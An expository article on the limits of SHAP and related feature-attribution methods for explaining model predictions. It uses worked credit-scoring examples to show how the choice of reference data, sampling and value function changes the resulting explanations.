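# Limits of SHAP and Other Feature-Attribution Explanations: Training Data, Expertise and Outside Context

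## What a SHAP explanation says and how it is computed

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. For a single prediction, such as one applicant's credit score, a SHAP method assigns a positive or negative number to each input of the model. The numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference value. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the name in 2017. Lloyd Shapley had published the underlying rule in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among the players, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought it to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*.

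### Why people want predictions explained

A trained model is a function that takes a list of features (inputs such as income or blood pressure) and returns a number, such as a score, a price or a probability. Training sets the constants inside the function so that its outputs come close to the known outcomes in a collection of past cases. When the function is a weighted sum of a few features, anyone can read off the weights. Many of the most accurate models can't be read this way. A tree ensemble may combine the outputs of a thousand decision trees, and inspecting its constants will not show why one applicant scored 60 and another 75.

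Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, distinguished judging a single prediction from judging a whole model. Someone acting on a prediction has to judge that prediction. A doctor whose software suggests flu, for example, can do more with the suggestion if it comes with the symptoms that counted for and against it. Someone deploying a model has to judge the model as a whole, and test accuracy can be a poor guide. In their example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but explanations of single predictions showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Anyone who reads English can tell that this pattern will fail on other text, but only because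 they already know what the words mean.

Law is another reason to explain a model's predictions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, add the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

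### Dividing a prediction among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated an explanation as a small model in its own right. An additive feature attribution has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i$$

where *M* is the number of features, each *z* is a switch (1 if the feature is known, 0 if it is not), φ₀ is the reference value and φᵢ is the number for feature *i*. With every switch on, the sum should equal the model's prediction. That is what the method promises: a complete account, in which each point of difference from the reference belongs to some feature and nothing remains over. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods already had this form and differed only in how they arrived at the φ's.

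Calculating them is complicated because the amount a feature adds usually depends on which other features have already been included. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a model of survival on the Titanic and an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on a fare of 72. Including his age raised his predicted chance of survival in every order the chapter tried. Including his fare or class raised or lowered it, depending on which features came before. Shapley's solution is to average each feature's effect over all the orders. For the boy, this gives +0.25 for age, +0.02 for class and +0.01 for fare, with positive and negative effects partly cancelling out in the last two averages.

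Chen and colleagues explain the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Call a set of employees *S* a coalition and its profit *v(S)*. The fair share of employee *i* is the average amount by which profit rises when *i* joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *M* players and |*S*| is the number of players in the coalition *S*. The term in square brackets is what *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i* if the players arrive in random order. The members of *S* can be ordered in |*S*|! ways and the players after *i* in (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ways, so |*S*|!(*M* − |*S*| − 1)! of the *M*! possible orders meet this condition.

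To use this on a model, one replaces employees with features and profit with the model's output. A company can open with half its staff, however, and a model with ten inputs generally cannot run on five. Somebody has to lay down what the output would be if only some of the features were known. This rule is the value function, and the model does not come with one. The simplest choice takes a single comparison case, the baseline, and borrows the missing values from it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it as

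$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

where *f* is the model, *x* is the case to explain and *x′* is the baseline. Interventional SHAP averages this over many reference cases, while conditional SHAP fills the gaps with values that are likely given the known ones; the two agree when the features are independent of one another.

Shapley proved that, once the value function is fixed, only one way of dividing the total satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

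- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the reference value.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same number.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each feature's number is the sum of its numbers in those two.

Much of SHAP's reputation rests on this uniqueness, but the attributions are unique only for a given value function, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi list several value functions from the literature that all produce valid Shapley values but give very different results for the same prediction.

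### A loan decision worked through

Suppose a lender's model computes a score from two yes-or-no features, *A* for a stable job and *B* for low debt:

score = 40 + 20*A* + 10*B* + 20*AB*

The last term is an interaction that adds 20 points when a person has both a stable job and low debt. The applicant has a stable job but high debt (*A* = 1, *B* = 0) and scores 60. The baseline is a person with low debt but no stable job (*A* = 0, *B* = 1), who scores 50. The explanation has to account for the 10-point difference between their scores. With two features there are four coalitions, and each needs one run of the model.

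| Features taken from the applicant | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Job only | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Debt only | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Job and debt | 1 | 0 | 60 |

We can move from the baseline to the applicant in two orders. If the job comes first, the score rises from 50 to 90 and then falls to 60, so the job adds 40 and the debt takes away 30. If the debt comes first, the score falls from 50 to 40 and then rises to 60, so the debt takes away 10 and the job adds 20. The averages are +30 for the job and −20 for the debt, which sum to the required 10.

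Neither number is one of the model's constants. Both can be derived by splitting the changes from the baseline into pieces, as the uniqueness proof also does. One piece is +40 whenever the applicant's job status is in the coalition, and another is −10 whenever the debt is. These add up to +30 for the full coalition, but the actual change is +10. The remaining −20 is a joint piece that applies only when both are present. It arises because the applicant's high debt removes the bonus that a stable job would otherwise have earned. By the dummy and efficiency axioms, the first piece goes wholly to the job and the second wholly to the debt. By symmetry, the joint piece divides equally, −10 each. Additivity then gives 40 − 10 = 30 for the job and −10 − 10 = −20 for the debt.

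Dividing joint effects equally is a choice of convention. Always introducing the job first would give +40 and −30, which also add up to 10. Lundberg and Lee derived their uniqueness result from three properties: local accuracy (their version of efficiency), missingness (absent features get zero) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, its attribution must not fall). They argued that these properties made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample, showing that introducing features in a single fixed order also satisfies all three.

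Some evidence suggests that people find the convention natural. Lundberg and Lee gave online participants two short stories, one about a sickness score that was 5 with either of two symptoms and 2 with both, and asked them to assign the credit. The most common answers matched SHAP much more closely than rival methods. The groups were small, with 30 people for one story and 52 for the other, and everyone could see the entire model. The result supports a notion of fair division, but it has little bearing on whether a loan officer can interpret a chart of forty features from a model that nobody can inspect.

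### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so two features need four model runs and thirty need more than a billion. Practical SHAP software therefore either estimates the SHAP values from a sample of coalitions or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works on any model that one can run. It draws a sample of coalitions, computes the value of each and fits the additive formula *g* to the results by weighted least squares. A coalition of size |*S*| gets the weight

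$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

which is largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. For the empty and the full coalition the formula gives infinity, so the software instead forces the fit to pass through those two points exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting, and with all coalitions included, the regression returns the Shapley values. The loan example confirms it. The two numbers must sum to 10, and they should come as close as possible to the +40 that the job adds alone and the −10 that the debt adds alone. The pair +30 and −20 misses each target by 10, and any other pair with the same sum has a larger squared error.

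Because KernelSHAP uses a sample of coalitions instead of the full set, its estimates vary somewhat each time they are computed. Regression uses model runs efficiently because each coalition's value informs the estimates for all the features, whereas in direct sampling methods a run informs at most two. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports that the most effective known improvement to KernelSHAP's sampling is to draw coalitions in pairs, each with its complement. The paper explains that this works because paired sampling is equivalent to fitting a formula that also includes interactions between two features.

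*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, a faster way to compute exact SHAP values for tree ensembles. The algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of all coalitions, grouped by size, would reach each leaf. Computing time therefore grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every feature. Explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

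When a tree splits on a feature outside the coalition, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Suppose the loan model is a tree that splits on job and then on debt, and three quarters of the training applicants with stable jobs had low debt. The coalition containing only the applicant's job is then worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 60 = 82.5, compared with 90 under the single baseline. The training data therefore serve as the reference data, even though nobody chose them for that purpose.

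This is the path-dependent variant. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists it as one of three variants in common use for trees, along with those that use a fixed baseline or an explicit background dataset. The SHAP Python package implements all three. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that path-dependent SHAP is the most popular because it is fast. However, it can produce different explanations for two trees that compute the same function.

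TreeSHAP replaced Saabas's heuristic, which credits features only in the order in which the tree splits on them. Lundberg and colleagues showed the problem with this heuristic using two small disease models. The first gives a risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 whenever there is a cough, so it splits on cough first. Cough therefore matters more in the second model, and for a patient with both symptoms its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35, but its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25.

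### LIME and integrated gradients

The additive formula also covers two well-known relatives of SHAP, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, switches parts of the input off at random and runs the model on the altered copies. It then fits a simple linear model, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. KernelSHAP follows the same procedure but replaces LIME's weights, which are chosen by judgement, with those that Shapley's axioms require. The choice of weights can change the total. For example, an ordinary regression that weights the four loan coalitions equally also finds +30 and −20, but it starts from 55 instead of the baseline score of 50, so its total is 65 when the applicant scored 60.

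Integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. SHAP switches features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the orders; integrated gradients moves all of them together along a straight line and adds up the model's rate of change on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

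The results again sum to the difference between prediction and baseline. If the loan formula accepts values between 0 and 1, its average rate of change along the line is 30 for the job and 20 for low debt. The job value rises by 1 and the low-debt value falls by 1, so the results are again +30 and −20.

Integrated gradients and Shapley averaging do not always agree. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley averaging gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out tree ensembles. On a deep network it takes 20 to 300 gradient calls, whereas Shapley averaging for an image of 10,000 pixels has 10,000! orders to average over.

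### Three limits

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that they all depend on assumptions. These assumptions matter at three points for someone who relies on SHAP.

SHAP values depend on both the training data and the reference data. The training data determine the model, here the constants 40, 20, 10 and 20. A lender with a different history of applicants would have different constants, and SHAP would describe those just as exactly. The calculation does not test whether the learned pattern still holds for the people the lender scores today. The reference data determine the baseline with which an applicant is compared, and a different baseline would change the +30 and −20 even with the same constants. The two datasets can differ, as when a bank trains its model on ten years of national applications but compares an applicant with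 last month's approvals at one branch. Better reference data will not repair a model trained on the wrong population, and even a well-trained model can yield a useless explanation if the applicant is compared with the wrong people.

The numbers are also easy to misread without training. To read −20 correctly, a person must know who the baseline was, what scale the score is on, and that the figure is an average that includes half of a joint effect. Clearing the debt would raise the model's score by 30 points, to 90, but an applicant could reasonably read −20 to mean that it would add 20. The 30-point increase itself describes only the model's formula. Whether clearing the debt would make the applicant more likely to repay is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions answer such questions only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Experts in other fields struggle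 too. One participant in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under the GDPR, called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me".

Finally, a SHAP explanation leaves out every fact that was not a feature. Suppose the applicant has just signed a contract for a job at twice the salary. The model has no input for this, so the score remains 60 and the explanation remains +30 and −20. Efficiency makes the omission easy to overlook, because the contributions add up exactly even when the most important fact about the case is missing. An outside fact may still influence the score through a proxy, a feature that carries information about something the model was not given, but SHAP then credits the proxy. Someone has to supply the missing information. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a package that uses a language model to write up SHAP results, has a field where users can type background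 information.

A practitioner therefore first checks that the model's patterns hold for the cases at hand, then chooses the reference data and the value function, and then runs KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or another algorithm that suits the model. After confirming that the SHAP values sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, the practitioner reports them and states what the prediction was compared with. The decision-maker considers them alongside what is known about the case from other sources.

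## Choosing the reference data

The loan example compared the applicant with a person who had low debt and no stable job, but the lender could have chosen a different baseline. The model has only four possible combinations of inputs, so a short table can cover every baseline. The applicant is the same in every row, with a stable job, high debt and a score of 60.

| Baseline | Baseline's score | Value for stable job | Value for high debt |
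|---|---|---|---|
| No stable job, low debt | 50 | +30 | −20 |
| No stable job, high debt | 40 | +20 | 0 |
| Stable job, low debt | 90 | 0 | −30 |
| Stable job, high debt | 60 | 0 | 0 |

High debt gets a SHAP value of zero when the baseline also has high debt, because replacing one high debt with another leaves the score unchanged. The same is true of the job. A SHAP value of zero may therefore mean that the model ignores the feature, or only that the applicant and the baseline have similar values for it. *Explaining a simple OR function*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, uses simulated data in which all women and children survive a disaster and all men die. If the baseline is a man, a girl's youth and sex each get half the credit for her survival, but both get zero if the baseline is a woman, who also survives.

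The sign of a SHAP value can change with the reference group too. Suppose the lender adds 2 points to the score for every 1,000 euros of income, with no interactions. The SHAP value of income is then 2 points for every 1,000 euros the applicant earns above the reference group's average. An income of 40,000 euros gets +10 when the reference group is all applicants, who average 35,000, and −24 when it is approved applicants, who average 52,000. The lender could correctly tell the applicant either that income helped or that it hurt, as long as it named the reference group.

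### Explanations as comparisons

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, made the comparison the starting point of the method. They proved that interventional SHAP values for a reference group are the average of the values computed against each member separately, which follows from the additivity axiom. If the reference group is the four people in the table, the job gets (30 + 20 + 0 + 0)/4 = +12.5 and the debt gets −12.5. The group's average score is 60, the same as the applicant's, so SHAP splits a difference of zero into two values that cancel.

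One argument for deliberately choosing the reference group draws on cognitive psychology. People tend to explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one, and what counts as normal depends on who is asking. If a student wants to know why grading software gave an essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the essays.

Merrick and Taly compared two choices of reference data for a model of default risk trained on data from the American lender Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to two decimal places. When they compared the borrower with only the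 applicants the model would accept, whose average risk was 0.05, the accounts contributed 0.11 and those three features contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons, but the three features that seemed irrelevant in the first made up 0.07 of the 0.23 difference between this borrower's risk and the average for accepted applicants.

Attribution software usually compares a case with an average. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the question then becomes why the model gave this output rather than its expected output, but there may be no case with the expected output. If half of a lender's applicants score 40 and half score 90, the average is 65, a score that nobody can get from the loan formula.

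Averages can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. Merrick and Taly's model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for nine o'clock one May evening. Averaged over the whole dataset, the hour of the day had a SHAP value of only 3, yet it had the largest value of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Nine o'clock added 140 rentals when compared with a cluster of hours that averaged 28 predicted rentals, and subtracted 247 when compared with a cluster that averaged 375.

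Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to two more cases in *Do Not Explain Without Context*. One was a borrower who had defaulted although the model's prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when they compared this borrower with all customers or with those who had repaid. When they compared the borrower with other defaulters, past payments more than 90 days late and the use of revolving credit mattered more, and the attribution for revolving credit had the opposite sign. The other case was a model's estimate of a goalkeeper's market value. The goalkeeper's reflexes rating of 82 raised the estimate a great deal relative to all footballers, raised it less relative to all goalkeepers, and lowered it relative to the most valuable goalkeepers.

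### Five choices of reference data

A lender in practice has five main options.

| Reference data | Question | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | Why does this applicant score differently from that one person? | Cheap, exact and easy to describe |
| Random sample of the training data | Why does this applicant differ from the average training case? | Usually at hand, and shows what was normal for the model |
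| Random sample of current cases | Why does this applicant differ from the people the lender scores now? | Up to date |
| Chosen contrast group | Why does this applicant score below those whom the lender approved? | Closest to what people tend to ask |
| K-means summary | Why does this applicant differ from a few typical profiles? | Fast, and almost the same on every run |

A single baseline works well when it is a real person or a meaningful standard. Filling it with zeros or averages causes problems because the values may be impossible for a person, such as a blood pressure of zero or a score of 0.4 on a yes-or-no measure of stable employment. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains neural networks that model physical systems, recommends a mean baseline for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density.

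Artificial reference values drawn evenly from each feature's whole range can be just as misleading. Merrick and Taly tried them on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars. For one person, nearly all the attribution (−0.79) went to capital gains, although that person had none, like over 90% of the people in the dataset. Almost every artificial reference case had capital gains. With real people as reference data, the attribution to capital gains was −0.03.

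*RelShap* (2026) argues that drawing real reference cases from the training data rather than the full dataset has a negligible effect on the explanation if the two have similar distributions. The choice matters more when the population has changed since training. If average income among applicants has risen from 35,000 to 41,000 euros, an income of 40,000 receives an attribution of +10 when compared with the old applicants and −2 when compared with the new ones. Using a recent sample changes the comparison but does not update the model.

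A contrast group gives the analyst the most freedom, which can be used to hide bias. If a model marks women down and the lender compares a rejected woman only with other women, interventional SHAP will give her sex a value of exactly zero, for the same reason that the job got zero against a baseline with a stable job. *RelShap* cites earlier work showing that adversarially chosen reference data can substantially distort SHAP explanations. An auditor should therefore ask who picked the group and what its members have in common.

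The reference group may also be too small to give a stable average. TrustyAI, a Python library for explanations, can generate artificial reference cases for which the model gives a chosen output. That solves the shortage, but the explanation then compares the applicant with invented people.

### Redrawing the reference sample

Even with the right group, software usually takes a random sample of it, and another sample gives other numbers. Suppose incomes in the lender's files have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. The average of 100 random applicants will typically miss the true average by about 2,000 euros, which moves the +10 for income by 4 points. Merrick and Taly gave a 95% confidence interval for this error. If *N* is the number of reference cases and *sᵢ* is the standard deviation of feature *i*'s values across the separate comparisons, the interval around the average φ̄ᵢ is

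$$\bar{\phi}_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the income example, the margin of error is about ±8 points, and halving it takes four times as many reference cases. In the bicycle model, the estimated attribution for the hour of the day was −10 with 100 reference cases, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate had the wrong sign.

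Common practice allows errors of this size. The SHAP documentation calls 100 to 1,000 random cases a good size for its tree explainer, and Merrick and Taly noted that KernelSHAP gave a warning for samples of more than 100. Yuan and colleagues (2022) questioned the advice to use 100 after finding that both SHAP values and feature rankings for neural networks fluctuated when samples were small.

Woźnica and colleagues had made a stronger claim in 2021, that small changes in the data can reverse the conclusion of an explanation. They deliberately altered a heart disease dataset while keeping the distribution of every variable almost the same, and a clear upward trend in the explanation disappeared. They tested partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, and a related type of chart. They were warning about deliberate manipulation, and left open how much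 SHAP varies by accident.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the accidental variation. They trained five types of model, from a decision tree to the FT-Transformer (a neural network for tabular data), on each of four datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. They held the model and the case fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with a new random sample of 100 training cases as reference data. For each case, they checked whether the two explanations agreed in each of the ten possible pairs of runs.

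In almost every pair, the overall distance between the two sets of SHAP values did not exceed the benchmark for random variation. The rankings were much less stable. With the FT-Transformer, the set of top three features differed in 24% of pairs on the income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on the diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers.

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, and the five runs failed to agree on it for 67.7% of borrowers. This was the worst of the published cases. The top feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs on German Credit and 5.9% on the diabetes data. The rankings probably change because many features have similar SHAP values, so a small shift can reorder them. In some models on Give Me Some Credit, rankings were less stable for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

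Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all of this to the reference sample, because they could not fully control KernelSHAP's random choice of coalitions. That choice matters little for Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features, because their budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every combination. German Credit has 16 features and over 65,000 combinations. There, two neural networks still gave different top-three sets in roughly 9 to 13% of pairs when all 790 training cases served as reference data, so the reference sample could not vary. On the diabetes data, where the budget covered every combination, the disagreement fell to zero once they used the full training set.

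Larger reference samples reduce disagreement, but slowly. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, increasing the reference cases from 100 to 1,600 reduced disagreement about the top three features from 49% to 19%. A method that picks a more representative sample of 100 reduced disagreement about the top-ranked feature from 42.9% to 32.0%.

Attributing the prediction to groups of features may also help. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared six methods for time series by changing the reference data ten times. KernelSHAP was the most sensitive to these changes, while the paper's own method, which scores related features and stretches of time together, was consistently stable. This is only weak evidence, because the test used a single case from each of four datasets.

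### Why a k-means summary has a different target

K-means clustering seems to be an easy way to choose the reference data. The algorithm sorts the training cases into clusters, and KernelSHAP uses the cluster centres as reference data, each weighted by the size of its cluster. In experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the results hardly changed from run to run.

However, they give different numbers. SHAP needs the model's average output over the reference cases, which generally differs from the model's output for an average case. Take three people from the loan example who have a stable job and low debt, a stable job and high debt, and no stable job but low debt. Their scores are 90, 60 and 50, with an average of 66.7. Two of them have a stable job and two have low debt, so a single centre, rounded to values that occur in the data, is a person with both, who scores 90. The applicant's job counts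 0 and the debt −30 against that centre, but +10 and −16.7 against the three people.

Using more centres narrows the gap, because each one replaces fewer and more similar cases, but 100 centres were not enough on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Hwang and colleagues compared each explanation with one that used the whole training set. For the decision tree, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with k-means, against 6% with random samples of the same size. Rerunning the k-means version would not have revealed the problem, because it gave nearly the same answer every time. A k-means summary is defensible if the analyst means to compare the applicant with typical profiles and reports it that way, but it was much worse than random sampling at approximating the average over the training data.

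### Matching, repeating and reporting

The most important remedy is for the analyst to write down the question, including the comparison, before running the software, and then take the reference data from the comparison group. If the question is "Why did this applicant score lower than the people we approved last year?", the reference data should come from last year's approved applicants. Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* gives the same advice and warns that attributions may change significantly with another baseline. The support for this approach comes from the mathematics and from worked cases like the Lending Club one.

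Evidence from users is less encouraging for contrast groups, which are reference cases whose model outputs fall in a chosen range. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley explanations with 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. The version that used a contrast group concentrated the attribution on the fewest features, but the odds that participants called it clear were 0.68 times the average. The odds were 0.57 times the average for a baseline of zeros and 1.52 times for the clearest version, which drew each missing feature separately from the data.

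None of the eight improved the accuracy of decisions. However, the study was blind and the screen looked the same for every version, so participants presumably did not know which group a case was being compared with. An explanation of why a payment looks riskier than approved payments is bound to confuse someone who thinks it compares the payment with all payments. The study did not test whether contrast groups help people who know about them.

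Repeating the calculation has firmer support, because the results of Hwang and colleagues show what a single run can miss. The usual objection is that repeated runs take too long. Explaining 9,000 borrowers once took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take five days. At that rate, explaining a single disputed decision takes about ten seconds per run. A lender can therefore do five runs whenever a customer appeals, even if doing them for every borrower would take too long. If there are few enough features to evaluate every coalition, using the whole reference group eliminates the problem.

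The report should then include the spread. Hwang and colleagues give an example for an applicant in the German Credit dataset whom the model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94.

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
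| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

They suggest calling a feature stable if it ranks in the top three in at least four of the five runs, a rule of thumb they have not validated. No feature passes here, so the three main reasons given in a refusal letter would have depended on the random draw. This case is extreme, as the median applicant in the same dataset has three stable features. The table also shows how much each feature's effect varies between runs, which a single run cannot show. Savings had a moderate effect in every run, whereas existing credits had almost no effect in some runs and one of the largest in another.

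Finally, the report has to name the reference data. *OperatorSHAP* recommends publishing the baseline with every attribution, because results from different baselines may not even be correlated. Sarpong and Commey see no fault in a method whose results depend on the baseline, but they do fault researchers who leave the baseline out or present the result as the only correct one.

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions:

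1. the model and the output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how the charts display it
3. the baseline or reference data
4. the value function
5. the way of sampling coalitions
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty
8. a check that the attributions change when the model's parameters or the training labels are randomised
9. measures of faithfulness to the model and of stability
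10. known weaknesses in the setting at hand

The list is a proposal, presented without a trial of whether it helps readers understand explanations. It is useful because it lets another analyst reproduce the numbers and see what the comparison was. However, a completed list can still miss a source of error, as the accompanying example does. It describes TreeSHAP on a credit model with 1,000 reference samples from the training distribution, and under item 7 it states that there is no sampling error. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 samples, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values.

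For the applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, an adequate statement might read: "Compared with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants whom we approved last year, your income lowered your score by 24 points. When we repeated the calculation five times with new samples, the figure was between 22 and 26."

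## Filling in missing features when features are correlated

Once the analyst has picked the reference data, the value function determines which of its values can replace a missing feature. Suppose we know only that an applicant is 20. Interventional SHAP would draw the applicant's years of employment from everyone in the lender's files, including people who have worked for 30 years. Conditional SHAP would draw only from people who match the known features, in this case other 20-year-olds.

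### One model, two explanations

In symbols, the interventional value of a coalition *S* is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

and the conditional value is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

𝔼 stands for an average, *x* with the subscript *S* for the known feature values of the case being explained, and the capital *X* for features that vary across the reference data. The vertical bar means "given that" and restricts the average to reference cases that share those known values.

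For example, the model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ returns its first input and ignores its second. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. In the case being explained, *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 2. The model predicts 2 and its average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 2 between the two features.

The two value functions differ for only one of the four coalitions, the one in which *x*₂ alone is known. Interventional SHAP fills in *x*₁ from all the reference cases, and the average is 0. Conditional SHAP uses only cases with *x*₂ = 2, and these tend to have a high *x*₁ as well. For normally distributed features, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the standard formula

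$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = \mu_1 + \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_2^2}\,(x_2 - \mu_2)$$

where the μ's are the means, σ₁₂ is the covariance of the two features and σ₂² is the variance of the second. Here that is 0 + (0.8/1) × 2 = 1.6.

| Known features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Under the interventional values, *x*₁ adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so the SHAP values are 2 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂. Under the conditional values, the order matters. If *x*₁ comes first, it adds 2 and *x*₂ adds nothing. If *x*₂ comes first, it adds 1.6 and *x*₁ adds the remaining 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 for *x*₁ and (0 + 1.6)/2 = 0.8 for *x*₂.

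The contrast is sharper when *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 2. The prediction is exactly average, and interventional SHAP gives both features 0. Conditional SHAP gives −0.8 to the first feature and +0.8 to the second, because the second feature's value suggests a high prediction, but the first feature's value is lower than the second would suggest.

### Inputs that never occur

To find the interventional value of knowing *x*₁ = 2, the software combines *x*₁ = 2 with values of *x*₂ drawn from all cases, regardless of their *x*₁. Half of these *x*₂ values are negative, although only about 0.4% of real cases with *x*₁ = 2 have a negative *x*₂. The mismatch is harmless here because the model ignores *x*₂, but it can be harmful when the output depends on both features.

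Suppose a lender's model uses age and years of employment. The applicant is 20, has worked for one year and scores 50. The baseline is a 50-year-old who has worked for 30 years and scores 70. SHAP also uses the model's scores for two mixtures of these people. A 50-year-old who has worked for one year is unusual but possible, and scores 40. A 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years cannot exist, so no training case constrained the model's output there. If that output happens to be 60, SHAP attributes 0 to age and −20 to employment. If it happens to be 100, SHAP attributes +20 to age and −40 to employment. Two models could therefore give every real person the same score but have different SHAP explanations.

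Filling in missing features is especially likely to produce inconsistent inputs when some features are calculated from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is the product of the first two. If the software keeps the first two and takes the third from another case, the third will almost certainly no longer equal their product.

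*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) measures how often such inputs lead to a wrong explanation. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of the cases, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every case correctly. A case is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct only if those five had the largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP gave a wrong explanation in a quarter of cases when there was hardly any noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level.

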